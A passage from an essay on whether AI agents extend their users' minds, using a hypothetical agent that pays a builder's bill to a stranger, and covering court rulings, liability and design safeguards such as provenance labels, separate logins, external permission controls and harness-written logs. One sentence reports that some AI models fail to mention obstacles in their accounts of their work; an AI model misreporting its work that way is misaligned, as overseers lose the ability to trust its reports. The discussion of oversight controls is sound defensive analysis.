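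On 4 August that court, the Ninth Circuit, set the order aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that it was the first court of appeals to decide such a question, and that it concluded that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns a temporary order, so it is a judgement about who is likely to win.

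The court could treat the Assistant's visit as the user's own without accepting the extended mind thesis, just as a person can enter a building with a key that isn't part of their body. The court's reasons were also about dependence. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

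The same facts could support Amazon, because instructions from Perplexity's servers suggest that Perplexity is doing some of the entering. The user's request seems to be the deciding factor. That reasoning is less secure for an agent that starts work on a timer, buys something overnight and reports it in the morning. The user would have given permission, but she wouldn't have directed that visit as a Comet user directs a search.

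### Are conversations with an AI confidential?

Two American rulings from February 2026 describe AI systems differently. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he then shared with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that the prosecutors could use it. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities. In effect, he treated Claude as a third party Heppner had confided in.

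In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff who had no lawyer to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The judge applied a different rule, which protects what a party prepares for a lawsuit. A party usually loses that protection only by revealing the material to an opponent or making it likely to reach one. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so using it revealed nothing to the other side.

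The rulings are easier to reconcile than descriptions of them suggest. Rakoff also rejected the second kind of protection, but he did so because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction, whereas Warner was conducting her own case. He suggested the outcome might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, since Claude might then have resembled an expert working for them.

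If Claude had been part of Heppner's mind, using it would not have disclosed anything to anyone, so Rakoff's reasoning about disclosure would fail. But Heppner might still have lost, because prosecutors can often obtain a diary that nobody else has seen, and the same would apply to Otto's notebook. The rulings therefore give Mira little reason to expect her agent's notes to stay private, and they don't settle whether the notes are part of her mind.

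### Mira's payment in California

Suppose Mira, the builder and the stranger all live in California, and the bill is for $4,000. The builder has the simplest claim, because Mira owes him for his work and paying somebody else doesn't settle the debt. He doesn't have to show that she was careless, and the agent's part in the mistake doesn't matter. If he also sued her for harm caused by the late payment, AB 316 would prevent her from arguing in her defense that the agent caused it by itself.

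Mira can ask the stranger for the money back, because the law generally lets people recover payments made by mistake. An exception may apply if the recipient has innocently relied on the money. Courts don't normally require the payer to have held a mistaken belief, so it shouldn't matter that Mira had no belief about the account number. A company whose computer pays an invoice twice, for example, can recover the second payment without finding an employee who thought it was due.

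Her bank will probably owe her nothing. Federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but that limit doesn't cover transfers by a person the consumer has given access to, until she tells the bank to stop them. An agent isn't legally a person, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. But if the agent is her tool, the transfer was her own, and she authorised the agent to make payments.

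The developer is the hardest party to sue, mainly because California courts seldom allow claims for carelessness or defective products when the only loss is money. Mira would therefore depend largely on her contract, which the developer wrote and which may limit what it owes. Consumer-protection law might help if the developer had misdescribed how the agent handles account numbers. The developer is not allowed to argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it may point out that Mira had turned off the questions about ordinary payments.

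The extended mind thesis would change little for the builder, the stranger or the bank, but it could help Mira in a claim against the developer. If the false entry damaged her mind, she has suffered an injury to her person, and the limit on claims for purely financial loss might not apply. A court would have to recognise a new kind of injury, well beyond the doctrine of extended personality, which covers objects close to the body, such as a snatched plate. It would also have to accept that the entry was part of her mind even though she never endorsed it.

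### What the law can tell us about minds

The classifications depend heavily on what each court or legislature had to decide:

| Rule or ruling | Question | How the AI system counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Who answers for false advice to a customer? | A tool, as part of the airline's website |
| Sanctions on lawyers | Who vouches for a brief? | A tool of the lawyer who signs |
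| AB 316 | May a defendant blame the AI system? | Something the defendant made or used |
| US rules on electronic agents | Can a deal bind someone who never saw it? | A tool whose operations can count as its user's acts |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Who pays for harm from a defect? | A product |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who enters the website? | A tool, with the user as the one who enters |
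| *Heppner* | Did the defendant confide in his lawyer? | In effect, a third party |
| *Warner* | Did the plaintiff reveal her preparations? | A tool |

Courts could treat Claude as a product in a lawsuit over a defect and as a third party in a dispute over privilege, even though Claude is the same in both cases. They more plausibly use these labels to settle different practical questions than to mark where a person's mind ends. If the labels did mark that boundary, it would have to move whenever somebody filed a different kind of claim.

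None of these rules relies on the extended mind thesis, so the law can hold people answerable for their agents without it. Together the rules cover most of Mira's case, though they handle some of it badly. The gaps come from limits on financial claims and from one-sided contracts, not from uncertainty about her mind.

It is weaker evidence that the thesis is false. Judges speak of tools and websites as most people do, and Clark and Chalmers already accept that their use of "belief" departs from ordinary speech. The law can also count things as a person's own for reasons unrelated to her mind. Under the US rules on electronic transactions, a message can count as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if she doesn't know it is there. This stops people from avoiding a message's legal effect by leaving it unopened, and it doesn't imply that the recipient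 believes what the message says.

The way the law classifies AI agents may also change. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible future in which the law treats an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. Gervais and Nay oppose making agents legal persons, partly because that could let the people who control them escape blame. If a legislature did make an agent a legal person, its user might no longer owe its debts, but whether its notes were among her beliefs would still depend on how she used them.

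## Design features that keep an agent separate from its user

How Mira uses her notes depends partly on how the developer built the agent. A developer who wanted to keep the agent clearly separate from her could design it to fail the conditions for being part of a mind. The agent could make her check what it tells her and draw her attention to itself while she uses it. It could also show her which notes she never approved and make clear whether she or the agent had acted.

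Someone who rejects the extended mind thesis may want the same features because they prevent mistakes. But a feature may keep the agent separate from its user without preventing any wrong payments.

### Making the user check

The simplest protection against automatic endorsement is to show the user where information came from. If Mira asked for the builder's account number, the agent would include a link to the email that contained it. ChatGPT already lists sources under some answers. But a link helps only if the user opens it, and Shaw and Nave's participants mostly accepted what their chatbot told them, right or wrong.

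An agent could also show where each record came from. This would be more useful than showing how sure it is, because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. "You told me this in March" and "I worked this out from an old email" deserve different amounts of trust, and the software can record the source without having to estimate its own reliability.

A stronger measure is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who chose healthier meal ingredients with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs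 that helped most, so a company that chose features by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

These methods suit problems that a person could solve alone, as do the rewards and feedback that made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful. Mira can't work out an account number by thinking harder, so making her guess first would be pointless. A useful review would give her something to compare the number with, such as the builder's last invoice, or prompt her to phone him.

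This kind of review wouldn't separate the whole agent from her mind, because she could still trust her notes about birthdays without checking them.

### Making the tool reappear

Philosophers call a tool transparent in use when a skilled user focuses on the task and no longer notices the tool. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) takes examples from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A carpenter whose hammering is going well is aware of the job but not the hammer, and a blind person using a cane is aware of what it touches but not the cane itself. Interface designers have often treated this transparency as an ideal. The philosopher Alva Noë, whom Wheeler quotes, thinks a doorknob may be badly designed if anyone notices it.

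Wheeler argues that this is the wrong ideal for some tools that use AI:

1. A neural network may classify things differently from the people who use it. In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of cars so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network that had learned to recognise cars no longer recognised them.
2. If the tool is transparent in use, its user may not notice such differences until they have done harm, for instance by affecting how she classifies other people.
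3. If the tool is also part of her mind, its classifications are among her own unconscious beliefs, and others may judge her for them.
4. So designers should sometimes make such tools noticeable.

Wheeler would like smart tools to attract users' attention without constantly interrupting them, as ordinary music does. He contrasts this with the music that the Muzak Corporation supplied to workplaces, which people were meant to hear but not listen to. It consisted of flattened versions of popular songs, calm when workers were energetic and livelier when they were tired. A map app's spoken directions already work the way Wheeler wants, because a driver can follow them smoothly and still notice one that sounds wrong.

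He concludes that designers of such tools should aim for an embedded mind instead of an extended one. This conclusion depends on the premise that a tool must be transparent in use to be part of a mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject that premise in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. Andrada, in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, questions some of the assumptions behind the usual descriptions of transparency.

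Wheeler discusses a difficulty for the premise. A biofeedback device can make a person aware of her own brain activity, but it would be very odd to say that this activity leaves her mind while she watches it. He suggests that the activity is then both noticed and transparent, because she is still experiencing the world through it. But one could say the same about the map app, since the driver hears the directions and still uses them to find her way. If so, making a tool noticeable doesn't guarantee that it stays outside the mind. Wheeler's practical advice still holds, because a driver who notices a direction can question it whether or not the app is part of her mind.

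In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish transparency in use, where a person uses a tool without noticing it, from reflective transparency, where the person can find out how the tool works. Otto's notebook has both. An agent that keeps a hidden profile of its user may have only the first, while an agent that has crashed but left its memory in readable files has only the second.

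Transparency about an AI system can cover its algorithms and data, or the hardware, energy and labour behind it. Andrada and colleagues also include how the system changes its user. Someone who always navigates by GPS may not know how this has affected her sense of direction. Mira could likewise read every note her agent has stored without realising that she no longer remembers any birthdays. The agent could show her this by occasionally asking her for a date before supplying it.

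Neither kind of transparency would have helped when the agent paid the bill, because Mira wasn't using it at the time. Wheeler distinguishes AI that normally operates without a user, such as a self-driving car, from other smart machines in a later paper, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*. An agent working without its user can make itself noticed only by interrupting her or waiting for her.

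### Changing the interface or teaching the user

Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that developers should change the signals that lead people to respond to a chatbot as a living being, instead of relying on disclaimers. Throughout human evolution, fluent conversation came only from living beings, so our brains treat it as a sign of one. Teaching people what agents are is unlikely to work, because knowing that a chatbot has no mind doesn't switch off this response, much as an optical illusion persists after one has measured the lines.

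In a 2,165-person experiment that Macrine cites, adding a synthetic voice to a language model made it seem more human and its information seem more accurate. The model's use of "I" affected trust in some contexts but not others. These results show that interfaces matter, but the experiment didn't compare interface changes with education, so it doesn't show that education fails. The autocomplete experiments support Macrine more directly, because warnings didn't stop the suggestions from influencing people's opinions.

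Macrine suggests a further test in which everyone uses the same model and is told that it isn't conscious, but some people get plain text and others get a voice that says "I". Macrine predicts that both groups would give similar answers about whether the model has a mind, but that the second group would treat it more like a person, for instance by confiding in it more readily.

Macrine also lists nine common interface features, along with less human-like alternatives. For example, "I think" could become "The model outputs", and a model number could replace a name. Macrine would replace memory that continues across sessions with separate sessions and explicit limits on what carries over. For Mira, this would remove much of the reason for having a persistent agent. Macrine presents the effects of these changes as predictions that still need to be tested one by one.

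Design features that keep people from mistaking an agent for another person can also make it easier for them to mistake the agent's work for their own. Macrine prefers a code-completion tool to a chatbot with a persona because the tool offers its output without conversation. But a tool that completes a person's sentences has no separate voice for her to argue with. A plain label such as "Mira's payment agent" would mark the agent as separate without suggesting that it is a person.

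### Marking what the user never approved

The condition of past endorsement is not met when an agent stores something its user never accepted. The agent could mark each entry as dictated, inferred or copied from a document, with the date and the original text. OpenClaw already records where its memory files came from, but a label beside the entry would be more useful to Mira than a record she has to look for.

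The software should add this label when it writes the entry, because people are bad at reconstructing it later, as Zindulka and colleagues found. The label also has to stay accurate when the entry is rewritten. When an update merged Jonas's address, which Mira had dictated, with an old email, the software should have removed the label "dictated" until she confirmed the result.

An agent could go further and store nothing without Mira's approval. But on the extended view, this could bring more of the store into her mind, because an entry she has approved comes closer to meeting the condition of past endorsement. Only the entries she rejected would be kept out. Approval also fails if there is too much to approve. If the agent proposed 3,000 notes from her old emails, Mira would probably accept them all at once, and it would be hard to say that she had endorsed any of them.

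Expiry dates are meant for memory entries that were true when saved but may no longer be. An organisation's time limit on stored chats can already cause Claude's memory entries to expire. But a fixed limit is crude, since it would delete a friend's nut allergy on the same schedule as last month's hotel booking. The agent could instead ask about an old entry the next time it mattered, such as whether Jonas still lives in Mill Lane before sending him a parcel.

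### Giving the agent its own name, login and limits

When an agent logs in as Mira, the records look as if she acted herself. A bank could instead give the agent its own login, limited, for example, to payments of up to 500 euros to accounts it has paid before. Mira could withdraw that login without changing her own password, and the bank's records would show whether she or the agent made each payment.

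In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) proposes that companies treat AI models as security departments treat powerful insiders. Even a well-meaning insider with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely adds that a bank doesn't let an analyst sign for its treasury account just because she is brilliant.

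Nadella wants the controls to be outside the model, following a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass whatever enforces its permissions. The model may ignore a note from Mira telling the agent not to pay new accounts, but it can't override payment software that blocks those payments. OpenClaw's approval settings already work on this principle.

Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, so that they can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's description. OpenAI found that its new models sometimes fail to mention obstacles, which is a reason for the harness to write the log. The log should record both the payment and which entry supplied the account number. Nadella also thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. That would help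 little with a payment that takes a few seconds while Mira is busy, unless the software also delayed payments to new accounts, perhaps by a day.

Nadella thinks the most trustworthy system is one that "enables us to trust the model the least". This is nearly the opposite of how Otto treats his notebook. Microsoft sells security software to companies, so it may profit from this advice, but the advice doesn't depend on that. Mira would find the advice harder to follow because she has no security department, so the developer or her bank would have to build most of these controls.

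Existing agents vary a good deal in how they identify themselves. According to Amazon, Perplexity's shopping assistant didn't identify itself as an agent. The agent MJ Rathbun had its own name and accounts, but Scott Shambaugh couldn't use them to find its anonymous operator. An agent's name helps settle who answers for its errors only if it can be traced to a person or a company.

A separate identity may also make users feel less responsible. In the delegation experiments, people had machines cheat for them far more often when they only set a dial than when they had to write explicit rules. A developer who gives an agent its own name should therefore also ask users for specific instructions and record them.

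### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft has also proposed rules for the models themselves, in a draft code for "Humanist AI" that its AI division published in September 2026. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes Humanist AI as systems that stay firmly under human control instead of acting on their own. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

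A model that followed this code would leave the builder unpaid if it could pay him only by breaking one of Mira's rules. That is the right priority, since a late payment is easier to fix than a payment to a stranger. But Mira's agent broke no rule when it paid. She had permitted ordinary payments, and no rule required the agent to treat a number it had inferred differently from one she had dictated. A code that makes models obey limits helps only if somebody has set the right ones. It also depends on training, which may not work perfectly, so the controls Nadella wants outside the model would still be necessary.

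### The cost of interruptions

Suppose Mira's agent pays twenty bills a month. If it asked about each one, she would get 240 questions a year, and the right answer would nearly always be yes. She would soon stop reading the questions or turn them off, as she did turn them off. If it asked only about accounts it had never paid before, she might get ten or fifteen questions a year and would have more reason to read each one. So a developer who adds more approval requests may reduce how much the user actually checks.

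For some disabled people, the interruptions do more harm. Wheeler describes devices that turn camera images into patterns of vibration on a blind person's skin. After a little practice, people who control the camera can judge the number, size and position of objects in front of them, and can pick them up. They normally stop noticing the vibrations. Some can attend to the vibrations with effort, but they then lose their experience of the objects, so a design that made users notice the device would defeat its purpose.

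Users may also be unable to do the checking they are reminded to do. Someone with Otto's memory may not know whether he dictated an entry, and Helen, who relies on glasses that recognise faces, can't compare the name they show with one she has forgotten. But a device can be helpful even when the user notices it. In one of Telakivi and colleagues' examples, a smartwatch helps a young athlete with ADHD by buzzing when his anxiety rises.

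### Accepting integration and protecting it

Some philosophers would rather have designers integrate the agent with its user. Carter, Clark and Palermos, whom Wheeler quotes, think that tools which extend the mind should bypass slow, deliberate attention. The best ones, they write, "join the 'cognitive party' without being constantly stopped at the sensory gates". On this approach, the law and the developer would protect the user so that she didn't have to stay on guard. They would treat her device more like a part of her, with safeguards against tampering, prying and unwanted updates like those described in the section on consent.

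This approach offers Helen a lot. She needs the right name the moment her grandson walks in, and glasses that nobody may alter without her consent help her more than glasses that keep telling her to double-check. Clowes and colleagues point out that keeping tools separate may make it easier to say who is responsible, but Helen might reasonably care more about recognising her family.

Integration is a much worse model for payments. Most of its safeguards protect people from what others do to their devices, but nobody tampered with Mira's agent. A law against altering her notes without permission would not have prevented the wrong entry for the builder. She also gains little from having her bills paid without her noticing, since it rarely matters whether a builder gets paid on Monday or Tuesday.

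A developer can use different approaches for different functions of an agent. It could let Mira's dictated notes come up quickly and quietly, protect them strongly against changes, and keep payments behind a visible barrier. If she later developed Alzheimer's disease, she might want the notes integrated more closely and payments approved by someone she trusted.

### Mira's agent redesigned

In a redesigned agent, the builder's bill might go through these steps:

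1. The harness looks for an account number that Mira has confirmed or that the agent has successfully paid before. It finds none.
2. It finds the number from the old email, marked "inferred, not confirmed". The payment software doesn't accept inferred numbers.
3. The agent shows Mira the bill and the email side by side, and asks her to check the number with the builder by phone.
4. When she has done so, the harness stores the number he gave her as confirmed. The agent then pays from its own login, and the log records each step.

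The second step matters most because it doesn't require Mira to notice anything. Anthropic's rule that Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory is stricter, but it might not be enough by itself, because an agent with access to her mailbox could find the same email on the day the bill arrived and draw the same wrong conclusion.

Her bank could provide another check. Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. The payer can still go ahead, so the warning stops an agent's payment only if the harness is set to halt when it receives one.

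| Feature | Would it have stopped the payment? | Would it help to settle who answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Source shown with each answer | No, because Mira never asked for the number. | A little. It would show that she could have checked. |
| Approval that shows only the name, amount and account number | Probably not. She didn't know the right number. | Yes, but it might put too much blame on her. |
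| Approval of new accounts that also shows the email | Probably, if she read the email. | Yes |
| Ban on paying inferred account numbers | Yes, unless the label was wrong. | Yes. If the ban failed, the developer would have to explain why. |
| Approval before storage | Perhaps, if the agent proposed only a few notes. | Yes |
| Expiry dates | No. The entry was only a few weeks old. | Hardly |
| Confirmation above 500 euros | Only if it made her check the number. | Yes |
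| Halt when the bank reports a mismatch | Yes, if the stranger's name was clearly different. | Yes |
| The agent's own name and login | No | Yes. They would show that Mira didn't make the transfer herself. |
| Log written by the harness | No | Yes. It would trace the number to the agent's inference. |

The name, the login and the log would only have helped afterwards, but they still matter to Mira. A log would let her show the developer that its software had stored a guess as a fact and then made a payment based on it. Otherwise, she would have only a bank statement that seems to show her sending 4,000 euros to a stranger.
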